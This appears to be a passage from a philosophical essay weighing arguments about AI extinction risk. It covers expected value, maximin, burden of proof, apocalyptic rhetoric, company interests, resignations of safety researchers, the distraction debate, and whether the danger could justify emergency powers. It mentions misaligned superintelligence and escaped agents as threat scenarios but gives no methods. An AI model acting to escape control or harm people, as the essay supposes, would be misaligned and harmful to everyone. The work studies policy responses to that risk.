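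Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. They admit there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but they set these aside because people use the high estimates to justify restricting freedom.

The usual reply is that a government that does nothing is also assuming a probability. Suppose that pausing AI would cause a million deaths by delaying new medicines, but would halve the risk of extinction. If that risk is p without the pause, the pause saves 0.5 × p × 8 billion lives on average, which is more than a million whenever p is above 0.025%. A government that rejects the pause to prevent the million deaths is acting as if the risk were below one in 4,000, even if it has never estimated the risk.

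Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may have another reason to refuse. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Similarly, a court can acquit someone for lack of evidence without believing that the person is probably innocent. This is a good answer, but courts demand so much evidence because we think punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. With extinction, doing nothing might be the worse mistake.

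The essay also goes beyond its own argument when it claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader objected, if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it.

### Expected value

The most common way to weigh an uncertain danger is to multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% equals about 30 million. By this method, almost any estimate in the surveys justifies a great deal of effort to reduce AI risk.

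The method gives strange results when the possible loss is vast. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10⁵⁸ people could live in computer simulations spread across the universe. If extinction would prevent all those lives, reducing its probability by one part in 10⁴⁰ is worth 10¹⁸ lives, over 100 million times the present population. A government that accepted this arithmetic could justify sacrificing millions of living people for a reduction in risk too small to detect.

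Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the possible reward is infinite. One objection to the wager is that another god might punish you for believing in the first one. Similarly, there is some tiny chance that AI would save those 10⁵⁸ lives from another disaster, and nobody can say whether that chance is larger than the tiny chance that AI would cause a disaster itself.

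You could ignore any probability below some threshold, but you would have to account for small risks adding up. If each of a million experiments had a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone, each might seem safe enough to ignore, yet together they would carry a risk of nearly 10%. The worry about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities if the surveys are even roughly right. Pascal's wager is a good objection to people who say the danger would matter at any probability, however small, but a poor one to Hubinger, who thinks the probability is above 10%.

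### How bad extinction would be

Expected value also depends on how much would be lost. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes three kinds of view about human extinction. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would involve. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because humanity would lose everything that would have come afterwards, such as future happy lives or the completion of science. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humans no longer existed, for example because nobody would suffer.

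The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the second war would kill 80 million more people than the first. On an equivalence view, these deaths are as bad as any other 80 million. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history.

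Nearly everyone in this debate, including most pro-extinctionists, would condemn an AI system that slaughtered humanity. The pro-extinctionist philosopher David Benatar, for example, wants people to stop having children but opposes killing people. They disagree about a case that Torres imagines, in which an AI system persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. Benatar would welcome this outcome, while the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes.

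The choice of view can also change what we should do now. Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 5% risk of extinction, and that waiting 20 years would cut the risk to 1%. Waiting would then save 4% of 8 billion people, or 320 million on average. But about 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, 600 million people would die during the wait who could have been saved. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive should therefore build it today. If they also count one future generation of 8 billion, waiting saves 640 million on average, so they should wait.

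The figures are invented, and someone who holds an equivalence view doesn't have to add up deaths this way. They could think that a company that kills people does something much worse than one that is slow to cure them. But the example shows that people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build AI.

### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. It is absurd as a rule for daily life, because it would stop you from ever boarding a plane to take a better job. The political philosopher John Rawls defended it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) only for unusual choices that meet three conditions: you have no reliable probabilities, you care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006),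 the climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner uses these conditions to say when extreme caution is reasonable, and adds that the threat must be realistic.

Extinction is unacceptable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we also have no reliable probabilities, so their criticism of expected value makes maximin easier to defend. The condition that people care little about further gains is much harder to satisfy. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with life as it is, but a parent whose child has an incurable disease would care a great deal about what AI could add.

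A deeper problem is that there may be no safe option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of precaution forbid every course of action, because each one carries risks. AI might kill everyone if people build it, but if they don't, an engineered plague might kill everyone for lack of a vaccine that AI could have produced in time. The worst outcome is the same in both cases, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A ten-year pause doesn't solve this, since the plague could come during the pause.

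You can break the tie by asking which disaster is more likely, but then you need the probabilities that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Or you can follow Gardiner and dismiss the plague as unrealistic, but that would be hard to do fairly, because a virus that kills everyone seems no more far-fetched than a superintelligence that does. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the costs of the precautions and the new dangers they create.

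### Reasoning from possibility

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that some gambles are wrong whatever the odds. When a technology might threaten humanity's existence, he thought, we should give the bad forecast priority over the good one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Although you may stake your own savings on a hope, nobody may stake the whole of humanity to make life better. Jonas did allow that a leader might risk everything to prevent a supreme evil.

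On this view, the prospect of wealth or longer lives couldn't justify building an AI system that might kill everyone. Jonas's rule is less helpful if the system is meant to stop a plague that might also kill everyone, because then the forecast is bad whether or not the system is built.

His rule also needs some limit on what counts as possible, since people can imagine a way for almost anything to end the world. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without harm. That was a much better reason to dismiss the possibility than an invented probability. We have no natural record of harmless superintelligences, so nobody can dismiss the danger from AI in the same way. But the people who raise it should still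 have to describe a mechanism that fits what we know.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin applied a similar idea to nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985). Deterrence makes nuclear war less likely, but nobody can reliably say by how much. If one side gives up its weapons, a war in which both sides use them becomes impossible. Goodin thought that when estimates of probability are this unreliable, we should prefer a policy that rules the disaster out to one that relies on good odds.

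A country can make a two-sided nuclear war impossible by disarming alone, though it might then face other dangers, such as conquest. Someone could similarly argue that never building superintelligence would make an AI catastrophe impossible, while safety research only makes one less likely. But a company that stops building AI can't rule out a catastrophe if its rivals continue. Only a ban that everyone obeyed could provide the certainty Goodin wanted, and whether people could enforce such a ban is itself a matter of probability.

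### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions take away people's freedom. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* begins with the danger instead. It argues that urgent investigation and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology humanity might not survive.

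Part of this dispute disappears if we separate what people claim about the risk from what they want to do about it. Anyone who states a probability should give reasons for it, whether it is Hubinger's 10% or a claim that the risk is negligible. The lack of proof that AI is dangerous is evidence of safety only if people have looked where they would have found the danger.

The more burdensome an action is and the harder it is to undo, the more evidence it needs. You don't need proof that your house will burn down before you buy a smoke alarm, but the fire brigade needs a very good reason to demolish your house to save the street. A credible account of how AI could cause a disaster is enough to justify research or a duty to report accidents, even if nobody can quantify the danger. A permanent ban would need much stronger grounds, because it would deprive people of whatever good AI could do.

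It also matters who would bear the risk. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is reasonably safe before selling it, because patients would suffer if the company were wrong. AI developers impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, which is a good reason to ask the developers for evidence too. But a drug trial can reveal a danger by harming a few volunteers, while no trial of this kind could show that a superintelligence will never harm everyone. Requiring complete proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban, but complete proof of danger would come too late to act on.

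We can reasonably ask developers to justify each step towards more powerful systems with evidence that outsiders can check. Anthropic is in a poor position to object that the public should prove the danger first, because its own researchers say the danger is real enough to worry about. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the most senior employees are the most concerned.

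## Fear of the apocalypse, company interests and the charge of distraction

Anthropic's employees may sincerely believe that AI could cause human extinction and still be mistaken. Some critics try to explain the belief without supposing that the danger is real. They say people who fear AI are retelling an old religious story, or that AI companies make money from the fear. Other critics worry more about the effects of the belief, and say talk of extinction distracts governments and the public from harm AI is already doing.

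### The shape of a prophecy

Many prophecies about the end of the world follow the same plot, which Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, divides into six stages. The world is corrupt, a prophet announces what is coming, people suffer, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and paradise follows. In the AI version, technology will free us from our flawed bodies and minds. Mass unemployment comes first, then a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, a few gifted engineers work out how to align it, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The argument runs roughly as follows:

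1. Warnings about AI follow the pattern of religious prophecies about the end of the world.
2. Those prophecies grew out of people's anxieties, and the world did not end.
3. So warnings about AI probably grow out of the same anxieties, and governments need not give them much weight.

The first premise is only partly true, because the six stages combine the hopes of people who are building AI with the fears of people who want them to stop. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone doesn't expect a paradise afterwards.

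The conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because the plot fits true and false warnings equally well and so can't help us tell them apart. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, their warning would fit most of the plot and would also be true.

Even a religious prophecy can come true. In the early 1490s the friar Girolamo Savonarola told the people of Florence that God would soon punish Italy, and in 1494 a French army invaded. His visions were no reason to expect an invasion, but anyone who concluded from this that none was coming would have been wrong.

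Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse. The list would contain only failures however dangerous the world was, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. Still, it shows that people are prone to false alarms and that a prophet's confidence means very little without evidence.

In *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), Farrell compares AI's engineers to a church in schism, with one sect terrified of godlike machines and the other worshipping progress. He calls a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen the creed of the second sect, since it uses the words "we believe" 113 times. Farrell himself prefers to compare AI with markets and bureaucracies. His religious comparison is fairer than Thelot's because it also applies to optimists. If resembling a religion were a reason to ignore people who expect disaster, it would be an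 equally good reason to ignore people who expect AI to make us immortal.

Farrell traces both sects to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. But Good had already argued for an intelligence explosion in 1965, and people can check his argument step by step, whatever they think of its admirers.

### Machiavelli, Hobbes and Morgenthau

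The political theorist Alison McQueen studies what apocalyptic beliefs do to politics. *Political Realism in Apocalyptic Times* (2018) examines three realists, writers who explained politics by power and interest, who lived among people expecting the end of the world. McQueen found that they criticised apocalyptic beliefs, made use of them and sometimes came to share them.

Niccolò Machiavelli saw Savonarola dominate Florence with his sermons until the authorities executed him in 1498. In *The Prince*, he concluded that unarmed prophets come to ruin. Yet he ends the book by pleading for a redeemer to free Italy from the barbarians, and his plea invokes miracles from the Book of Exodus.

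Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* soon after a civil war in which many people on both sides believed they were fighting the battles of the last days. He argued from Scripture that God's kingdom will begin only when Christ returns, so nobody can claim its authority now. He also gave his readers something else to fear, the state of nature, which McQueen reads as an apocalypse without God that people can prevent by obeying the state.

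Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist after the Second World War, distrusted politicians who turned conflicts into crusades. But by the 1960s he was using apocalyptic language himself, because he wanted Americans to face the danger of thermonuclear war.

McQueen calls what Hobbes and Morgenthau did "redirection". Cross (2023) explains in *Climate Change and the Politics of Apocalyptic Redirection* that apocalyptic thought proper treats the catastrophe as a prelude to utopia, whereas redirection treats it as something to fear and prevent. McQueen cautiously suggests that a "salutary fear" of this kind might get people to act on climate change. By the same distinction, someone who wants to halt AI because it might kill everyone is redirecting apocalyptic thought, while someone who wants to hurry through a dangerous period to reach the abundance beyond it is closer to apocalyptic thought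 proper.

She is cautious about apocalyptic rhetoric because it can give people what she calls a false sense of moral clarity. In the Stanford News interview *Stanford political scientist studies apocalyptic political rhetoric*, she says that people who believe they are in a final battle against evil become more willing to use terrible means, such as torture and genocide. Her examples are the medieval pogroms and the European wars of religion.

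The debate about AI shows signs of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who has warned about extinction for over twenty years, has argued that we should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent AGI. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* also quotes his answer when someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He said there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population", with some room to spare.

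That answer depends on how certain you are. The Truthdig article cites a study in which 3 billion people survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, so roughly 5 billion would die. Suppose that stopping AI would remove a 10% chance of extinction. That would save, on average, 800 million of the people now alive, which would justify at most a 16% risk of such a war. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone would accept even a war that was sure to happen. McQueen's warning is therefore most useful to people who think the danger is real, who should be especially suspicious of their certainty when it seems to permit something dreadful.

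Cross objects to salutary fear on different grounds. He argues that it passes off the interests of fairly comfortable people as the interests of humanity, and uses a 2019 protest convoy against an Australian coal mine to show why such language wins little popular support. His objection is weaker against warnings of literal extinction, which would kill the poor along with the rich, than against warnings about the loss of humanity's "potential". The Truthdig article makes a similar distinction, saying that everyone should care about extinction but that few people would mourn the loss of a future in which trillions of digital people live in computer simulations.

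McQueen recommends what she calls a tragic view of politics, in which people avoid both certainty and resignation and keep working on problems they may never solve. This is good advice, but a government can't use it to judge how dangerous AI is. *Hoping for an apocalypse?* (2021), a review of her book, is even less hopeful than she is about how much the realists can teach us.

### Companies that profit from fear

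Many critics think money explains the warnings better than religion does. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", who must build a dangerous technology before someone less responsible does. The journalist Karen Hao makes a similar case in *Empire of AI* (2025). Colonial powers used to say that a good empire had to be strong enough to defeat an evil one, and Hao thinks AI companies justify themselves in much the same way. The argument might go like this:

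1. AI companies benefit if people believe that AI could end the world. The belief makes their products seem immensely powerful, which attracts investors, and it gives each company an excuse to race.
2. The companies and their employees are among the loudest sources of the warnings.
3. People tend to say, and even to believe, what benefits them.
4. So their warnings are a poor reason to think that the danger is real.

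This modest conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the danger is unreal, because the origin of a belief doesn't make it false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that your front door has a weak lock. A neighbour with nothing to sell would call 90% of weak locks and 10% of good locks weak. If the neighbour says yours is weak, the chance rises to 69%. A locksmith who sells replacements might call 95% of weak locks and 80% of good locks weak. If the locksmith says yours is weak instead, the chance rises only to 23%.

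An AI company's interest in warning about AI doesn't make the danger any smaller, but it is a reason to check the evidence independently. People can do this with some of the evidence. For example, a government institute documented the attacks on real organisations in July 2026, so nobody has to take an AI company's word for them. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is much harder to check. It rests on little except his judgement, so his interests matter more.

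His interests conflict, however. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. That is a strange way to advertise a product. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of what they sold. AI is somewhat different because the ability that makes it frightening is also what customers want to buy. A system that could outwit humanity could presumably also do useful work such as accounting.

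O'Sullivan's version of the first premise has another difficulty, because he says that the role of guardian requires "minimal regulation" but also complains that the warnings led governments to regulate. A 2023 American executive order required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government, and Britain set up the taskforce that became AISI. These measures mostly targeted the companies that supposedly told the story to avoid oversight. A defender of O'Sullivan could reply that rich companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor.

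Money can't be the original source of the fear, since Butler and Turing had no AI to sell. Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that his former manager, Hubinger, has worked on these problems for almost ten years, starting long before language models made money. But O'Sullivan is more persuasive about how the idea spread. Wealthy philanthropists paid for research on AI risk, and young researchers could see that the field had jobs.

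Interests can also lead people to dismiss a danger. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) recalls the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch. The company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, has said that slowing AI down amounts to murder. If we discount warnings from people who profit from AI, we should also discount their reassurances.

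### People who resigned

If warnings were only a way to make money, few people would give up a well-paid job to make them. Coxon, a 27-year-old who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He said the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to move fast, though, as Stanciuc points out, he didn't call it fake. Coxon also said private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to develop such powerful systems.

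David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, left soon afterwards (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He thinks that OpenAI has "thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works for systems as capable as today's (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026), and he doesn't think a missing rule is to blame.

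These resignations are good evidence that some insiders mean what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right. Someone who leaves a technology company usually keeps the shares they have already earned, and may gain a large audience. The public also hears from an unrepresentative group, since employees who see no danger have no reason to resign over it. The strength of the evidence also depends on what each person could know. Robinson could see for himself whether OpenAI was careful, but writing safety reports does not give anyone special knowledge of the chance of human extinction.

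Bengio went further in October and told researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In his letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that he spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. Self-interest had led him to understate the danger rather than exaggerate it. He has an interest now as well, because he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it, also in October. But his advice is hard to see as marketing for AI companies, since it would deprive them of staff.

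It is less clear whether researchers should follow the advice. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for the independent evaluator METR, says many of his friends in the industry fear that less conscientious people would replace them. That may be true of any one researcher. But if they all reason this way, they all stay, and together they have far more power than any one of them. OpenAI's staff showed this when they forced the board to take Altman back.

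Coxon and Bengio agree with the companies that AI is dangerous, but they reject the inference that a responsible company must therefore build it first. The interest argument is strongest against that inference, because a company gains little by saying only that its product may kill everyone, but a great deal by saying that this is why it should hurry. Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that companies admit the risks of their products, offer no convincing technical solution, and then say that they are locked in a race.

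### The distraction argument

A belief can distract people whether it is true or false. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give the fullest version of this criticism:

1. Governments, researchers and the public have limited time, money and attention.
2. Making extinction by AI a global priority would take some of these away from present problems, such as surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers.
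3. The present problems are real and well documented, while extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely.
4. So extinction by AI should not be a global priority.

Richards and colleagues don't want to end research on extinction. They compare it to defence against asteroids, on which people spend relatively little because an impact is improbable. One of them is a vice president at Google, which has an interest in how people see AI, but their argument doesn't depend on anyone's testimony.

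The third premise assumes that the danger is small, which is what worried researchers and sceptics disagree about. Someone who interrupts a meeting about a leaking roof to say that the building is on fire distracts everyone, but the interruption is justified if there is a fire. The distraction argument therefore can't show that the danger is small, though it can show that a false alarm would be harmful, which gives people a further reason to be careful about raising the alarm.

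The second premise is about cause and effect, so researchers can test it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers.

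The frightening headlines worked. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about the public, the same headlines should have lowered people's concern about immediate harms. The results for those harms were as follows:

| What people rated | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
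|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

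The last column is roughly the chance of seeing a change this large if the headlines made no difference, after allowing for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Figures below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant. Only one rating fell, and the fall was not quite significant. The third study was larger and didn't reproduce it. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

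This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least for a few minutes. Nobody knows whether years of such headlines would. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they may not resemble the general public. A more important limit is that people can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a parliament has to divide its budget among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulation.

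### Evidence about governments and experts

Swoboda and colleagues looked for distraction in institutions. Critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was real, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

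Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, although they allow that some distraction may occur. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

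Their examples show that a government can deal with present harms while people are talking about extinction, but not that it does as much about them as it otherwise would. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Warnings of extinction then persuade it to spend 300 hours, half of them on extinction. Present harms now get 150 hours, 50 more than before. But if ChatGPT alone would have led the committee to spend 200 hours on present harms, they get 50 hours fewer because of the warnings.

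O'Sullivan cites the same 2023 executive order as Swoboda and colleagues but draws the opposite conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues note that it addressed bias, fraud and job losses, while O'Sullivan points out that its toughest requirements applied to the largest models and to future systems. Both descriptions are fair, but neither shows what the order would have contained if nobody had mentioned extinction. Farrell gives a more suggestive example. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, extinction and AI's promise took up the main programme, while other topics went to a separate event called the AI Fringe.

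Fear of extinction doesn't seem to preoccupy experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). But the question covered just five years, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2040 might have chosen disinformation.

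Price asks why we can't care about both kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with them. Often we can. A rule that makes companies report accidents is useful whether the accident involves a biased hiring program or an escaped agent. But some measures conflict. Richards and colleagues point out that a ban on publishing powerful models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but also make AI harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies monopolise it. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias from training data, which helps people now but may do nothing to prevent extinction. In cases like these, a government has to decide how much weight to give each danger, even if it calls one of them a distraction.

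## What the danger would permit governments to do

A government that put preventing extinction above every other goal could use the danger to justify almost any measure, even if the danger weren't real, as long as enough people believed in it. A 2025 article in New Humanist cites YouGov polls in which the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023.

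### Humanity's survival as a political argument

In *Menschheit als Argument* ("Humanity as an Argument", 2020), the political theorist Cord Schmelzle asks how politics would change if many people thought humanity's survival was at stake. He starts from securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that ordinary political rules no longer apply to it. In the account that the political scientists Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed, people may still argue about how to respond to the threat, but anyone who doubts that it is a threat seems irresponsible, and the government can then ask for powers it would not otherwise get.

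Schmelzle adds that securitization can backfire on the government. A state that justifies its power by promising security invites people to judge it by whether they are secure. If they are not, they may conclude that it has no right to rule.

Ordinary appeals to security often fail to silence opposition, because security is only one value among several. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people who accepted that the virus was dangerous still said that governments had to weigh even the right to life against other rights. An appeal to humanity's survival is harder to resist, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

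1. Nobody can pursue any value unless people exist. Many activities, such as science or keeping up a tradition, would also lose much of their point if humanity had no future.
2. Humanity's survival is therefore a "meta-value", a condition of all the others.
3. If people think that a foreseeable and preventable danger threatens it, they will tend to exempt measures against that danger from the usual weighing of values.
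4. So appeals to humanity's survival can narrow debate, authorise new powers and discredit institutions that fail to prevent the danger, and they can do all this more strongly than ordinary appeals to security.
5. These effects depend on what people believe, so they can damage democracy whether or not the danger is real.

Schmelzle is thinking mostly of climate change. He expects citizens and states to act on such beliefs too. People who think the state has failed to protect them may feel entitled to take direct action, and he mentions activists in Manchester who damaged about 80 SUVs. A state may also feel entitled to intervene in another state whose conduct endangers everyone, much as some strategists now propose sabotaging a rival's AI projects.

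The reasoning he expects people to find persuasive has a gap, because something can be necessary for every value without outweighing every value. You can't do anything without breathing, but you wouldn't give up your job and your family to make your air supply slightly more reliable. If a government abolished elections to cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, it would raise humanity's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point. That might still be worth a great deal, but the government would have to weigh it against what people lost.

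This gap doesn't refute Schmelzle, because he is predicting what people will accept. So far the evidence from AI is mixed. Heads of government have heard warnings of extinction, but the White House accord of September 2026 created no new legal requirements, and people still argue openly about whether the danger exists. According to New Humanist, there has been little public protest either, perhaps because superintelligence might also bring cures for disease. A frightening event could change this quickly. In spring 2020, democracies restricted basic freedoms within weeks because of a virus that came nowhere near ending humanity.

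### Whether justice would still require democracy

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024), the philosophers Porter and Gibbons argue that the danger gives us a reason to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice. They work within the theory of John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what their own place in it would be. Rawls thought people choosing this way would insist on an equal vote for everyone.

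The parties don't know which generation they belong to either, so they would choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have let humanity die out. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about one in six. They also point out that Rawls put basic needs before the equal liberties, since people can't use a liberty if they are starving, and that he allowed unequal liberties where these would benefit the people who had less.

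Democracies seem badly suited to this kind of problem. One vote rarely decides an election, so voters have little reason to study technical questions or to give up mistaken beliefs that their friends share. Politicians want results before the next election. But Porter and Gibbons claim only that it is doubtful whether democracy always minimises existential risk, and that nobody knows which system would. The parties therefore have a significant, though perhaps not decisive, reason to permit experiments with systems that keep the other liberties but not the equal vote. A country might, for example, give well-informed citizens more influence or choose its legislators by lot.

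The whole argument against the equal vote rests on the premise that democracy may not always minimise existential risk. That is surely true, but it is also true of nearly anything else that justice might require. Free speech may not always minimise the risk, because somebody could publish instructions for making a plague. If this sort of doubt were a significant reason to drop the equal vote, it would also be a significant reason to drop free speech. Porter and Gibbons accept that other requirements of justice might have to be dropped for similar reasons. It seems more sensible to conclude that the doubt is a very weak reason to drop any of them until someone has evidence that a particular alternative would be safer.

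They compare the parties to a man who has to bet on several races before he can inspect the horses, and who sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. He has good reason not to back that colt in every race. But if he backs the wrong horse, he can back another next week, whereas people who give up the equal vote may never get it back, because those who gained power would have to agree. Suppose that a democracy faces a 10% risk of existential catastrophe over a century. Another system would cut this to 8%, but it has a 3% chance of becoming a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. Porter and Gibbons also count such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so the total risk rises to about 10.8%.

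Porter and Gibbons would answer that they want only liberal experiments, in which every inequality of power benefits everyone. But the vote is one of the main ways people hold rulers to such conditions. The experiments would also provide little evidence about which system best prevents extinction, since we can't wait for extinctions to occur and then compare systems. Porter and Gibbons admit this and would instead look at how well each system makes long-term decisions in general. A democracy can try some of their ideas without giving up the equal vote, for instance by letting a randomly chosen assembly advise an elected parliament, although they suspect that a purely advisory body would achieve less.

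### Safety as the foundation of legitimacy

Even a country that keeps its democracy might suspend parts of it in an emergency. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) distinguishes two levels of legitimacy, meaning an institution's right to rule. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its citizens safe, now and in future. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use its power in ways they find acceptable. Today that usually means respecting democracy and individual rights, but in other periods it has meant having a ruler of the right family or religion.

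The two levels rarely conflict in normal times. When they do, Mittiga puts safety first, because people have to survive before they can live well. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the American Civil War, and democracies confined people to their homes in 2020. In either case, most citizens did not conclude that their government had lost the right to rule.

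Mittiga would allow such measures only if they are necessary, have a reasonable chance of ending the crisis, and go no further than the crisis requires. He also thinks a government can't justify them by pointing to a threat it created. When protests over a metro fare spread across Chile in 2019, the government sent in soldiers and imposed curfews. Mittiga thinks this response was illegitimate because the authorities' own violence was the main danger. He describes his argument as a warning to act on climate change before only authoritarian methods are left.

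If foundational legitimacy depends on future safety, a government that let companies build AI systems nobody could control might start to lose its right to rule before the systems had hurt anyone. This counts against doing nothing at least as much as it supports emergency powers.

Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, object that a crisis is not an emergency. Anyone can proclaim a crisis, but a legal emergency exists only when the proper authority declares one, and the declaration changes what the state may do. They compare a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract. Emergency powers are for dangers that are urgent, sudden and temporary, when a legislature can't respond in time. Climate change is urgent, but there is time to pass laws. Lazar and Wallace infer that people who want to use emergency powers against it think democratic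 governments are unwilling to act, rather than unable, and are therefore rejecting democracy. They also point out that the leaders of the Weimar Republic ruled by decree so often that Germans were used to it when Hitler did the same.

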